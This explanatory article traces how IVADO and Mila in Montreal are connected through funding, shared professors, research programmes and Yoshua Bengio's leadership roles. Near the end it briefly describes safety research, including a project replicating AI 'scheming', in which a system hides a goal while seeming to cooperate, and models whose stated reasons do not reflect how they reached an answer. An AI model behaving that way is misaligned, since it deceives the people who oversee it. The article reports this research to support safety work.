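# IVADO, Mila and Yoshua Bengio: how Montreal's two AI research institutions are connected

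## What are IVADO and Mila, and how did both arise in Montreal?

IVADO and Mila are artificial intelligence (AI) research institutions in Montreal. IVADO is a consortium led by Université de Montréal with four partner universities, and it describes its work as research, training and knowledge transfer in AI. Its name comes from the French for Institute for Data Valorization. Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit institute for machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples. Mila is separate from IVADO but belongs to its network as an "academic member", a research centre that keeps its own management and budget. The network had 14 academic members in 2024, according to IVADO's *Moteur d'une IA robuste, raisonnante et responsable* (2024).

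### Mila: from university laboratory to non-profit institute

Mila is much older than IVADO. In 1993 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at Université de Montréal, founded the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs there. It later became MILA, as Mila (2019) recounted when it opened its present offices in the Mile-Ex district.

The laboratory made its name in deep learning. A deep learning system is a network of simple calculations arranged in many layers, each working on the numbers produced by the layer before it. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts that connection's strength slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the network can translate a sentence or recognise an object in a photograph,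 though nobody has written rules for either task. Mila lists its main contributions as language modelling, machine translation, object recognition and generative models (systems that produce new text or images).

In 2017 Université de Montréal and McGill University jointly created a new Mila, with support from the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. The new institute became a non-profit organisation in July 2017, according to Mila (2018). Mila's current history page puts that step in 2018, but the earlier date is better supported, because Mila gave it, with the month, only a year after the event. *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020), a critical study of the province's AI funding, also places the incorporation in the summer of 2017. By July 2018 Mila had a board of 12 business and academic leaders, which had appointed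 Valérie Pisano as president.

Even after Mila's incorporation, its professors normally hold a post at a university and are affiliated with the institute. The university employs them, gives them their academic rank and awards their students' degrees. Mila provides offices, computing power, support staff and a community of several hundred other people in the same field. Mila's *Un pôle mondial d'intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2021) describes the result as a single house for research teams from Université de Montréal, McGill and other universities.

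The first holders of federal AI chairs at Mila show how this works. Colleret and Gingras list 20 of them for 2018 and 2019, each with a university post:

| University | Chairholders affiliated with Mila, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|
| Université de Montréal | 8 |
| McGill University | 7 |
| HEC Montréal | 2 |
| Polytechnique Montréal | 1 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 1 |
| University of British Columbia | 1 |

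The rule has exceptions. Nine of the 20 also had ties to companies, and two of those nine were adjunct professors with positions at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Their university posts were probably secondary. But most of Mila's professors belong to both Mila and a university (Université de Montréal or McGill), so a grant to a university can end up supporting work at Mila.

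### IVADO: an alliance that won a federal grant

IVADO began with Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal, which share a campus and are together called Campus Montréal. Polytechnique and HEC have affiliation contracts with the university, but each of the three keeps full autonomy over its mission, governance and operations, according to the partnership agreement from HEC Montréal (2024).

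The campus had a long record in operations research, the mathematics of making good decisions under constraints. An operations researcher writes down the available choices (which bus runs which route), the limits on them (the number of buses, the drivers' hours) and a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as cost. An algorithm then searches for the best combination within those limits, which is hard because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the problem. GERAD, an operations research centre with members from HEC Montréal, Polytechnique and other universities, dates from 1979.

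In May 2015 the three institutions launched a joint research chair in data science for real-time decision-making and recruited Andrea Lodi, an optimisation specialist from Bologna, to hold it. The chair had about $22 million over seven years. Polytechnique Montréal's *Harnessing big data* (2015) described the chair's purpose as combining data science with operations research, and IVADO took up the same combination on a larger scale.

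Sources disagree on when IVADO was founded. National Bank (2017), one of its founding members, gave 2015 in a joint announcement with IVADO. IID's *Université Laval's Institut on intelligence and Data and IVADO become academic partners* (2021) gives 2016. IVADO was active before the three institutions won their federal grant that year, so Colleret and Gingras cannot be right that they used the grant to establish it. The web page now titled IVADO's *Academic Members* (2016) has a creation date of 15 January 2016, almost eight months before the award. On the day of the award, HEC Montréal's *IVADO receives a $93.6 M grant from Canada First* (2016) described an institute that the three schools had already launched. That October, IVADO (2016) appointed Gilles Savard as general director to succeed the interim director, François Soumis, who had rallied researchers from all three institutions to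 the project.

IVADO was founded in 2015 and obtained substantial funding in 2016. It counts its results from 2016, which may be why the later date is so common. The idea predates both years. In IVADO's *Pour des transferts réussis en intelligence numérique et une création de valeur* (2021), Savard placed the start of the "adventure" ten years earlier, when only a few people believed in it.

IVADO received $93.6 million from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a federal competition among universities and colleges. The fund announced $900 million for 13 projects on 6 September 2016. The largest award, to Dalhousie University for ocean research, was less than $200,000 bigger than IVADO's, according to figures in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Bibeau announces $213,187,000 to transform research at Université de Montréal* (2016).

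HEC Montréal put IVADO's total budget at $234.1 million. The federal grant made up 40 percent, industrial partners pledged $110.4 million (47 percent), and the three universities put in the remaining $30.1 million. The companies committed their money to knowledge transfer, training and new technologies "to meet their specific needs", so IVADO probably had much less freedom in spending that money than in spending the federal grant. The total is best read as the value of all the activity the partners planned around IVADO.

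IVADO's legal position also differs from Mila's. Colleret and Gingras list Mila among the non-profit organisations set up since 2017, along with IVADO Labs, a separate body that delivers AI projects to companies. They describe IVADO as a research institute of the three universities. The federal record fits that description. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists Marie-Josée Hébert at Université de Montréal as the recipient of the 2016 grant. She was the university's vice-rector for research and also chaired IVADO's board, according to IVADO's *Rapport mi-mandat* (2021). IVADO has its own board and management, but its main grant went through the university.

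### Why the proposal joined deep learning with operations research

The winning proposal was titled *Data Serving Canadians: Deep Learning and Optimization for the Knowledge Revolution*. "Optimization" here means operations research, and there was a scientific reason for pairing it with deep learning. In an October 2016 slide, Québec's chief scientist summarized that reason by describing artificial intelligence as knowledge plus decision (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2016). The knowledge comes from learning from data and the decision from operations research.

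In the bus example, a learning system can use years of ticket data to predict how many passengers will wait at each stop at eight in the morning. The transit company can't set a good timetable from that prediction alone, because the timetable also depends on how many buses it owns and how long its drivers may work. An optimisation program can find the cheapest timetable that serves everyone within those limits, but it needs the passenger numbers as an input, and if they are wrong, the timetable will be designed for the wrong demand. The two methods therefore complement each other. *L'intelligence artificielle et la justice* (2017), an IVADO slide presentation, gives examples that include routing a fleet of electric taxis, pricing airline tickets and planning radiotherapy.

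Combining deep learning with operations research may also have been a tactical choice, since the competition's rules rewarded it. The fund backs fields in which Canadian institutions are already strong enough to lead the world. A bid on deep learning alone would have relied heavily on Bengio's laboratory. By including operations research, the three institutions could present nearly 900 data scientists and two star researchers, Bengio for learning and Lodi for optimisation. In a 2021 brief asking the Quebec government for continued investment, IVADO argued that this blend of expertise makes Montreal and Quebec unique in the world. That claim deserves some caution because IVADO was seeking funding, but the case for combining the methods does not depend on it.

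IVADO's membership followed from the same pairing. IVADO's *About us* names Mila among the early academic members, at a time when Mila was still a laboratory of Université de Montréal. Mila's place in the network is therefore older than its non-profit status. A later list, IVADO's *Academic Members*, has seven members. The six beside Mila were:

- GERAD, the Group for Research in Decision Analysis
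- CIRRELT, an interuniversity centre for logistics and transportation
- Lodi's chair in data science for real-time decision-making
- the Centre de recherches mathématiques, a mathematics institute that dates from 1968
- Tech3Lab, which studies how people use technological interfaces
- Consortium Santé Numérique, a digital health group that Université de Montréal and its affiliates formed in 2019

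Three of the six work mainly on decisions and optimisation. Mila was one of several centres within IVADO, and the main one for deep learning.

### Mila's separate money

Mila's own founding money came from two other sources, and neither ran through IVADO.

In 2017 the Quebec government set aside $100 million to develop an AI cluster in Montreal and appointed a committee to advise on spending it. In May 2018 the committee recommended $80 million over five years for Mila, and the government agreed to provide up to that amount. The committee's two chairs were Guy Breton, the rector of Université de Montréal, and Pierre Boivin, who also became chair of Mila's board. Colleret and Gingras criticise the overlap between Boivin's two roles.

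The second source was the federal government's 2017 Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which had a budget of $125 million. The research organisation CIFAR administered the money and granted $44 million of it to Mila, partly for research chairs to recruit and keep leading university researchers. Most of the rest went to Mila's two counterparts, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

Colleret and Gingras put the public funding announced for Mila at $144 million, which looks too high because it counts all of Quebec's $100 million as Mila's. Mila's 2021 brief describes the $100 million as money for creating the Quebec AI cluster, and Mila put its own share at $80 million in 2018 and again in 2019. With CIFAR's $44 million, the total is $124 million. Even at this lower figure, Mila's public start-up funding was larger than IVADO's 2016 federal grant.

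### How the two sets of universities came to overlap

IVADO and Mila had three universities in common from 2017 on: Université de Montréal, Polytechnique and HEC Montréal. McGill had co-founded the new Mila and employed seven of the 20 chairholders listed above. But it was not one of the universities behind IVADO, though some of its professors belonged to GERAD. In 2021, the institute for AI and data research at Université Laval, in Quebec City, became IVADO's academic partner.

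That changed with R3AI, IVADO's programme for "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI, which won $124.5 million from the same federal fund in April 2023 (Polytechnique Montréal, *Canada First Research Excellence Fund announces major new investment in artificial intelligence*, 2023). McGill and Laval joined as partner universities. Mila also hosts professors from Laval, Université de Sherbrooke and the École de technologie supérieure, an engineering school in Montreal.

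| University | Role in IVADO | Role in Mila |
|---|---|---|
| Université de Montréal | Founder and leader | Co-founder of the 2017 institute |
| McGill University | Partner through R3AI | Co-founder of the 2017 institute |
| Polytechnique Montréal | Founder | Close partner since 2017 |
| HEC Montréal | Founder | Close partner since 2017 |
| Université Laval | Partner through R3AI | Has professors at Mila |
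| Université de Sherbrooke | Not a partner university | Has professors at Mila |
| École de technologie supérieure | Not a partner university | Has professors at Mila |

All five of IVADO's universities now have professors at Mila. Université de Montréal still has the most influence in the consortium. Its vice-rector for research, Vincent Poitout, chairs IVADO's board, on which HEC Montréal and Laval also have seats.

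## How does IVADO support Mila researchers and students?

IVADO mostly supports people at Mila through their universities. Typically, a professor or a university applies to IVADO, IVADO pays the university, and the university employs the researcher, so the money need not pass through Mila.

Mila's share of IVADO's funding is hard to measure because IVADO publishes its totals by type of award and sometimes by university, but not by research centre. The totals cover people in hospitals, law faculties and operations research centres as well as those at Mila. Only the lists of individual grant holders give some idea of how much reaches Mila.

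### Scholarships and postdoctoral grants

IVADO awarded 423 scholarships and grants, worth more than $19 million, to 404 students and postdoctoral researchers from 2016 to 2020, according to *Excellence, full steam ahead!*, its mid-term report on its first federal grant. Of these awards, 144 introduced students to research, 63 supported graduate students and 59 postdoctoral researchers. The other 157 came out of larger projects.

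The number of awards is a poor guide to total funding because award sizes vary widely. In the year to March 2021, an undergraduate award averaged $5,000, a doctoral scholarship $100,000 and a postdoctoral grant about $149,000, based on amounts in IVADO's *Rapport d'activités 2020-21*. That report also gives a different running total of 402 awards worth $30 million since 2016. Its figures for the year include research projects as well as scholarships, so the two totals probably cover different things.

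Under the postdoctoral funding rules IVADO set in 2020, full membership in Mila could make a McGill professor eligible to supervise a funded researcher. Any professor at Université de Montréal, Polytechnique or HEC Montréal could supervise one, but professors at McGill and the University of Alberta had to be full members of one of IVADO's research groups, such as Mila or GERAD. The regular grant was $70,000 a year, including benefits, for up to two years. IVADO sent it to the research office of the supervisor's university, which paid the researcher under its own rules.

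Two award holders from that period worked with Mila professors. Nicolas Loizou, a postdoctoral researcher with Ioannis Mitliagkas, studied the optimisation algorithms that train deep networks. Antoine Prouvost, a doctoral student, worked with Yoshua Bengio and Andrea Lodi on problems whose answers must be whole numbers, such as how many buses a transit company should run. Software for such problems often adds extra constraints, called cutting planes, which rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. There are many possible cuts, and choosing good ones saves a lot of computing time. Prouvost's project used machine learning to choose cuts that suit the structure of each problem. IVADO had won its grant for this combination of machine learning and operations research.

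The postdoctoral grants have since grown. The ones IVADO (2025) announced in May 2025 pay an $80,000 salary and a $20,000 research allowance each year for two years. Including the new recipients, IVADO had 21 postdoctoral fellows.

Some of Mila's part in the programme is non-technical. Catherine Régis, a law professor at Université de Montréal, supervises one fellow from 2025, who studies human rights institutions and AI governance, and another from 2026, who is developing an index of how well cities' AI systems represent diverse public values. Régis was an associate member of Mila, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a director at IVADO at the same time, according to Mila's *Catherine Régis Appointed Co-Director of the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2024).

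### Research projects

IVADO also funded 69 research projects worth $12.4 million between 2016 and 2020, or about $180,000 each. More than 140 students and postdoctoral researchers took part. In one competition, IVADO offered teams $100,000 to $150,000 a year for two years and required them to spend part of the budget on students and postdoctoral researchers. So a project grant to a Mila professor could support students who never applied to IVADO themselves.

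IVADO was often one of several funders. In 2020 it gave $100,000 to Bengio and the biologist Mike Tyers to speed up the search for COVID-19 drugs. Scale AI, a federally supported organisation that promotes AI in industry, added $125,000, and Lodi's research chair contributed $25,000.

A larger round followed in March 2022, when IVADO committed $6 million to five research programmes at $1.2 million each. Hundreds of researchers had helped choose the topics in a consultation that began in June 2021. An advisory committee then made recommendations, and IVADO's executive committee decided.

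This round offers something close to a count of Mila's share, because HEC Montréal's *$6 million invested in Québec-based transformative artificial intelligence research projects* (2022) gives the research centres of many of the 17 leaders. Three of the 17 have Mila beside their names:

- Yoshua Bengio, in the programme on discovering materials and molecules
- Christopher Pal of Polytechnique and David Rolnick of McGill, both in the programme on biodiversity and climate change

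Four others belonged to the operations research centres GERAD and CIRRELT. Mila was therefore well represented but not dominant, at least among the leaders. The announcement does not include figures on how each team divided its $1.2 million.

Researchers in the biodiversity programme combined AI with drones to map forests and analyse their plant life. IVADO says this work contributed to the Limelight Rainforest team's victory in the 2024 XPRIZE Rainforest competition.

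In 2024, IVADO introduced a smaller grant for untested ideas. Most of these exploratory projects receive about $100,000. Pal leads one of the seven projects on IVADO's 2026 list. His team will use AI to annotate and search more than 2,000 hours of orphan films, which no known owner looks after.

### Hiring professors

IVADO helped universities hire 27 professors between 2016 and 2020: 11 at Université de Montréal, eight at Polytechnique and eight at HEC Montréal. It had aimed for at least 25 over the whole term of the grant.

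An "IVADO professor" works for a university, not for IVADO. Universities propose candidates to IVADO, and a scientific committee selects from them; individuals can't apply directly. Each new professor receives up to $300,000 in start-up support, as well as mentoring and training, according to IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025).

The current cohort is larger. In 2023, IVADO planned 48 posts across its five universities. By November 2025, it had filled 30 and expected "more than 40" in total.

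Joining Mila is a separate step that many IVADO professors have little reason to take. The recent recruits include political scientists, clinicians and a professor of visual arts education. Others do join, such as Guillaume Dumas, who studies the brain and social interaction. He was one of ten new IVADO professors in 2020–21 and is an associate member of Mila. Ayla Rigouts Terryn, who works on language and machine translation, became an IVADO professor at Université de Montréal in 2024 and is also affiliated with Mila.

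### Why the same chair can count twice

A research chair gives a professor a title and several years of funding, usually on top of an existing university post. IVADO reported that its researchers received 44 new chairs in three years, but other organisations paid for most of them.

| Type of chair | Number | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 19 | Federal AI strategy, through CIFAR |
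| Industrial and institutional chairs | 13 | Companies and institutions |
| Canada Research Chairs | 8 | Federal government |
| FRQ-IVADO chairs | 3 | Quebec's research fund and IVADO |
| Canada Excellence Research Chair | 1 | Federal government |

Only the three FRQ-IVADO chairs came from one of IVADO's own programmes. The 19 CIFAR chairs, the largest group, are the federal chairs that professors hold through Mila or its two counterparts. CIFAR's first cohort of 29 chairholders across Canada shared $30 million, and Mila announced that 14 of them were its researchers.

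Mila reported these chairs as its own result and counted 48 active ones in 2021. Both institutions had a basis for their figures because the same professor could belong to IVADO's community and hold a chair through Mila, so adding 44 and 48 would count some people twice.

IVADO's 19 chairholders may include professors from outside its three founding universities. Only 11 of Mila's first 20 chairholders had posts at those three, while seven were at McGill. Unless the founding universities gained several more chairs in 2020, IVADO probably counted McGill professors who belonged to its network through Mila.

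Jian Tang, who uses machine learning to search for drugs, is an example of the overlap. HEC Montréal employs him and IVADO supported his recruitment, so he is one of IVADO's 27 professors. He was also in the first group of CIFAR chairs at Mila, and CIFAR has since listed him with both Mila and HEC Montréal. His chair therefore belongs in Mila's total and very probably among IVADO's 19. IVADO's results may thus include him twice, as a professor and as a chairholder, although CIFAR's programme paid for the chair.

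Foutse Khomh, a software engineering professor at Polytechnique and an associate member of Mila, received one of the three FRQ-IVADO chairs for research on testing machine learning software. Each chair is worth $100,000 a year for five years. IVADO's announced terms require the chairholder to spend half of the money on recruiting and supporting students and postdoctoral researchers from under-represented groups. Khomh also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a separate award under CIFAR's programme.

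Khomh also became a scientific co-director of IVADO in 2023. IVADO's *Foutse Khomh Appointed Director of Research and Innovation at Polytechnique Montréal* (2025) reports his move into a senior post at one of its partner universities. The same professor can therefore receive IVADO's support, belong to Mila and help direct IVADO's scientific activities.

IVADO and Quebec's research fund have continued to create chairs together. Two of the six chairholders in HEC Montréal's *IVADO announces the creation of six new research chairs in artificial intelligence* (2025), Dumas and Rigouts Terryn, have Mila affiliations. IVADO had already supported both as IVADO professors.

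### The joint school and online courses

IVADO and Mila have also run a deep learning school together, which had been held five times by the 2020 mid-term report. The sixth edition, in 2020–21, drew more than 400 participants from Canada and abroad, a quarter of them women, and brought the total number of participants to 1,359.

The school was part of IVADO's continuing education programme for professionals, so it did more to teach Mila's field to people who wanted to use it at work than to help Mila's own students. Scale AI offered workers in Canada discounts of 50 to 85 percent on most of IVADO's courses.

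IVADO, Mila and Université de Montréal also produced a standalone online course, *Deep Learning Essentials*. Mila's role in a second course, on bias and discrimination in AI, is less clear. IVADO's mid-term report credits the course to IVADO and Université de Montréal in one place and mentions Mila as a developer in another. The Future Skills Centre and Quebec's NovaScience programme helped pay for IVADO's online courses.

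### Does IVADO house Mila?

Mila has its own offices in Mile-Ex, and IVADO does not house it. IVADO's mid-term report presents the 100,000-square-foot hub there as part of the growth in Montreal's AI facilities since 2016, which may be one reason some people think IVADO houses Mila.

The organisations that IVADO lists at the hub include Mila, Microsoft, Scale AI, the research groups of Thales and the Royal Bank of Canada, and IVADO Labs, but not IVADO itself. IVADO Labs is a separate organisation, so its presence beside Mila does not mean that IVADO owns or rents space in the same building. The district makes it easier for researchers and companies to meet, but IVADO does not fund Mila through it.

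### R3AI and its research groups

Since 2023, most of this support has come under R3AI, which has a seven-year federal grant of $124.5 million. IVADO (2023) expected it to generate $500 million in total. A year later, IVADO put the total at $570.5 million, with $446 million to come from universities, companies and other partners. IVADO administers only the federal grant as a single fund.

The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *R3AI* summary lists IVADO Labs as the programme's leader. This must be a mistake, because the summary then describes Université de Montréal's research institute, which is IVADO.

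The main part of R3AI is its ten research groups, or regroupements. According to IVADO's 2023–2024 report, they receive $30 million over seven years and the equivalent of six full-time staff. The money is about a quarter of the federal grant and averages roughly $430,000 a year per group. The groups began with 176 co-leaders and researchers.

IVADO (2024) named 35 co-leaders in March 2024, after several months of consultation with its academic members and other AI researchers. Mila was one of the centres consulted, and at least five of the ten groups have a co-leader with a Mila affiliation:

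| Regroupement | Co-leaders with Mila affiliations include |
|---|---|
| AI and neuroscience | Blake Richards |
| Machine learning | Aaron Courville, Doina Precup |
| Implementation and responsible governance | Foutse Khomh |
| Environment | David Rolnick |
| AI safety and alignment | Yoshua Bengio, Christopher Pal |

Each group's co-leaders draw up a research programme, and the group's money then goes to projects within it. Slides from IVADO's *R3AI Research Regroupements Forum* (2024) show that the groups do this in different ways. The environment group set a deadline of 11 October 2024 for proposals and planned to approve projects two weeks later. The supply chain group planned a call for proposals that autumn. The machine learning group already had seven projects for its first year and intended to invite more the following spring.

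Mila has its largest role in the machine learning group, where Courville, Precup or Pal helped lead six of the seven first-year projects. One of the six is about AI agents that negotiate with each other on the web for people or companies. An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, while one that never does will miss deals that would help both sides. The group wants agents that can cooperate reliably and penalise those that take advantage of them.

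The supply chain group is closer to the operations research side of IVADO. Its four co-leaders come from HEC Montréal and Université de Montréal, and three of them led the 2022 programme on supply chains. The usual approach is to predict demand first and then optimise the plan. A single predicted number doesn't show how wrong it might be, but planning for every possible demand can make the calculation too large to solve. The group therefore works on methods that connect prediction and optimisation, and it planned to draw on the machine learning group for ways to measure uncertainty.

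Many researchers belong to several groups, so adding up the membership lists would overstate the number of people. Courville and Pal, for example, each appear on four of IVADO's lists.

The next round of funding will be more openly competitive. In June 2026 IVADO (2026) invited proposals for 2027 to 2030, offering up to $20 million in total for about 8 to 12 groups, with a maximum of $1.95 million each. Existing groups can apply to continue, and new groups can add up to three themes to the current ten. External experts assess the first-stage proposals and, together with IVADO's scientific leaders, judge how well each fits R3AI. IVADO's leadership then decides which teams may submit full proposals. The deadline for full proposals was 19 November 2026, and IVADO plans to announce its decisions on 5 February 2027.

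Each team's principal investigator and any co-principal investigators must come from IVADO's five partner universities. A Mila professor whose only university post is at Sherbrooke or the École de technologie supérieure can join a team but can't lead it.

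## What was Yoshua Bengio's role at IVADO, and what is it now?

Yoshua Bengio was IVADO's first scientific director. He left that post in March 2025 and became the consortium's Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director. Aaron Courville, a machine learning professor at Université de Montréal, took over as interim director that month and has held the post permanently since 30 April 2025.

IVADO's governance page still listed both men with these titles at the end of September 2026. The page was not fully up to date, because it left out a chief executive who had started on 1 September. But Aaron Courville's profile on Mila's website also gives his IVADO title.

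### Who decides what at IVADO

IVADO's *Call for Applications* (2025) describes the scientific director's job as developing a scientific vision, applying for grants, supporting research projects, representing IVADO abroad and leading its scientific committee. The director must be a full or associate professor at one of the five partner universities and can keep teaching and doing research. The term is four years and renewable.

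According to Morgan Philips' *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), a recruiter's advertisement for the post, the chief executive runs IVADO, which has more than 50 staff, and answers to the executive committee for all its work. Candidates had to be professors at Université de Montréal, Polytechnique or HEC Montréal, or able to become one, so the post remains tied to the three founding institutions in a way that the scientific one does not. The new chief executive is Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, a Polytechnique professor who works on risk analysis. CIRANO (2026), the Montreal research centre she previously led, announced her appointment in June.

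The board approves the scientific director, and the executive committee appoints the co-directors who work under that person. Funding decisions usually involve several of these people. Under guidelines from IVADO (2025), for example, the scientific leadership examines candidates for IVADO professorships. The executive committee also had to approve funding for anyone a university had already hired since March 2023. It made the final decision in the 2022 research round too. As director, Bengio therefore had a lot of influence over what IVADO studied, but he probably couldn't award its money alone.

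He now sits on three committees, but not on the board or the executive committee:

| Body | What it does | Courville | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Helps set long-term priorities and approves the scientific director | Observer | No seat |
| Executive committee | Oversees the chief executive and appoints co-directors | Member | No seat |
| Scientific committee | Guides IVADO's staff on R3AI's scientific programmes | Leader | Member |
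| International Advisory Board | Brings in experts from Google, the OECD and elsewhere | Member | Member |
| Technology transfer committee | Deals with putting research to use | No seat | Member |

### Bengio and Lodi: learning paired with optimisation

Bengio was IVADO's scientific director by January 2017, four months after the first federal grant. IVADO's *22 fellowships awarded in the fields of analytical data and business intelligence* (2017) reports that he announced 22 postdoctoral fellows from 13 countries that month. He may have held the post earlier, since IVADO says he played a key role from its creation.

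Andrea Lodi, an optimisation specialist at Polytechnique, served alongside Bengio as scientific co-director, according to IVADO's *Andrea Lodi*. Their two posts matched the two halves of the winning proposal, but did not strictly separate Mila from the rest of IVADO. Lodi was also an associate member of Mila, and he founded IVADO Labs, according to Mila's *Andrea Lodi*.

The two directors also did research together. With Antoine Prouvost, the doctoral student who studied cutting planes, they wrote *Machine learning for combinatorial optimization* (2021), a survey of methods for choosing the best option among a huge number of combinations. Software for these problems has to make many small decisions. Calculating the best one each time would take too long, so the software relies on rules of thumb that experts designed. Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost argue that machine learning should make more of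 these decisions. A program can learn to imitate a good but slow rule, or discover a new one by trial and error.

They also propose treating each optimisation problem as a single training example. A transit company solves a similar timetable problem every week, so a program trained on past weeks may find shortcuts for the next one. It may do badly on an airline's schedule, so the choice of training problems is very important. In one design they describe, the learned part only provides suggestions to a conventional algorithm, which still checks the answer, so a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong timetable.

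*Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020), a narrower survey, contrasts its scope with that of the trio's survey, which covers any "NP-hard" combinatorial problem, meaning one for which nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Researchers still cite the trio's survey, including in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (2025).

### Designing R3AI

Bengio's largest contribution as director was probably R3AI, the programme that won IVADO's second federal grant in 2023. *Mobilizing for Safe AI* (IVADO, 2024) says IVADO began the programme under his "scientific leadership", and IVADO (2025) later called him the "architect of the R3AI vision". The second description comes from the announcement of his successor, where praise is expected, and neither source specifies who wrote which parts of the plan.

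His research has influenced the programme, however. Two of its ten research groups planned to use generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method Bengio helped develop, according to slides from IVADO's *Forum des Regroupements de recherche IAR3* (2024). A GFlowNet builds a candidate, such as a molecule, one piece at a time. It is trained to produce candidates with probability proportional to their scores, so it should propose a molecule twice as often as one with half the score. An ordinary optimiser would return only the top scorer, which is risky when the score is a rough prediction. One of the two groups works on molecules and materials, and Bengio is not among its leaders.

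R3AI also needed more managers. In October 2023 IVADO (2023) appointed four scientific co-directors and a scientific advisor to work with Bengio, one from each partner university:

| Person | University | Responsibility | Link to Mila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilo Bzdok | McGill | Research programmes and academic relations | Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila |
| Aurélie Labbe | HEC Montréal | Academic partnerships | None listed |
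| Foutse Khomh | Polytechnique Montréal | Scientific and international activities | Associate member |
| Véronique Guèvremont | Laval | Innovation and effects on society | None listed |
| Aaron Courville | Université de Montréal | Advice on machine learning | Founding member |

Including Bengio, four of the six scientific leaders had ties to Mila. Operations research no longer had its own co-director, though Labbe belonged to Lodi's research chair. Guèvremont, a law professor, was responsible for the human and social sciences, which the original pairing had left out.

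The co-directors' first terms were three years, according to the job descriptions in IVADO's *Co-Scientific Directors*. Khomh left before his term ended. In February 2026 IVADO advertised his post as a ten-month interim job, and Christopher Pal of Polytechnique took it in March. Pal is a senior member of Mila and was involved in creating IVADO, according to IVADO's *Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director* (2026).

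### The changes of 2025

Bengio was still scientific director of both institutions in October 2024. He left both posts within weeks of each other the following spring.

IVADO announced Bengio's new role on 25 March 2025. The role would give him more time for research on "AI security" and for his international work on AI policy, according to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025). "Security" here almost certainly means safety, because the French word *sécurité* can mean either.

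Mila gave the same reason in its *Rapport d'impact 2024-25*, which says Bengio announced in March that he would become the institute's scientific advisor to spend more time on AI safety research and global policy. The report also cites LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 to develop safer AI systems. He left both directorships at the same time and for the same reason, so a disagreement with IVADO is an unlikely explanation.

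IVADO replaced Bengio faster than Mila did. It made Courville interim director immediately, gave other candidates until 11 April to apply, and confirmed him on 30 April, just over five weeks after the first announcement. IVADO later said that Courville had advised it since 2022. At Mila, Laurent Charlin served as interim scientific director from April to September, when Hugo Larochelle took over. Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's, had recently led Google's AI research laboratory in Montreal.

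Courville's appointment kept IVADO's scientific leadership closely connected to Mila. He is a founding member of Mila, holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and works in the same university department as Bengio. He and Bengio also wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with Ian Goodfellow.

Bengio has also kept his ties to Mila. In its 2024–25 report, Mila says it secured nearly $2 million in donations that year for his work on AI safety, public policy and reducing risks.

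### What Bengio still does at IVADO

Besides holding his committee seats, Bengio continued in two roles when he became special advisor. He co-led Regroupement 10, "AI Safety and Alignment", and co-organised a thematic semester on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

A thematic semester is a series of workshops on one subject. By 12 May 2025, IVADO had held the third major workshop of its semester on LLMs and transformers, the type of neural network that most LLMs use. Its partner was the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) describes a workshop on keeping even superintelligent language models safe, with discussion of approaches including Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning. IVADO had called Bengio's semester "upcoming" in late March, so he may have been helping to organise this series or a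 later one.

Regroupement 10 is a longer commitment. In October 2024 its leaders were Bengio, Pal and Dhanya Sridhar of Université de Montréal. IVADO confirmed Bengio's place in March 2025, but its current page on the group doesn't list the leaders. The group aims to identify harmful behaviour when AI systems interact with people or each other, understand why the systems make their decisions, and find ways to steer them towards safe behaviour.

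IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists 12 projects. Bengio works on two of them, and Courville on four. David Krueger of Université de Montréal leads one of the others, an attempt to replicate AI "scheming", in which a system pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Another is about the reasons language models give for their answers, which can sound sensible but have little to do with how the model reached the answer. One of the group's early ideas was to train a second network to check whether the model's explanations are consistent.

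Bengio's two projects are about AI systems that can consider several explanations at once. Suppose that patients who take a certain drug die more often than others. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. A system that settles on one explanation could give dangerous advice with great confidence. The safer course is to give each explanation a probability, using Bayes' rule:

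P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

The first term on the right measures how well the explanation fits the data. The second measures how plausible the explanation was beforehand, and can favour simpler explanations. Because the system still considers both possibilities, it can estimate the chance that the drug is harmful and advise caution.

The difficulty is the number of possible explanations. Researchers often write an explanation as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten allow more than four billion billion. No computer can score them all, so the group asked in 2024 whether GFlowNets could draw a sample of the most probable ones. Bengio's other project, with Siamak Ravanbakhsh of McGill, aims to make such calculations more efficient. One approach in the 2024 plan was to use symmetries,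 so that the computer needs to examine only one of two equivalent explanations.

This work is similar to Bengio's work at LawZero, a separate organisation. LawZero is developing a system to predict whether an AI agent's action could cause harm, and one of Bengio's 2024 questions for Regroupement 10 was how to reliably estimate whether an AI would break a social norm or safety rule.

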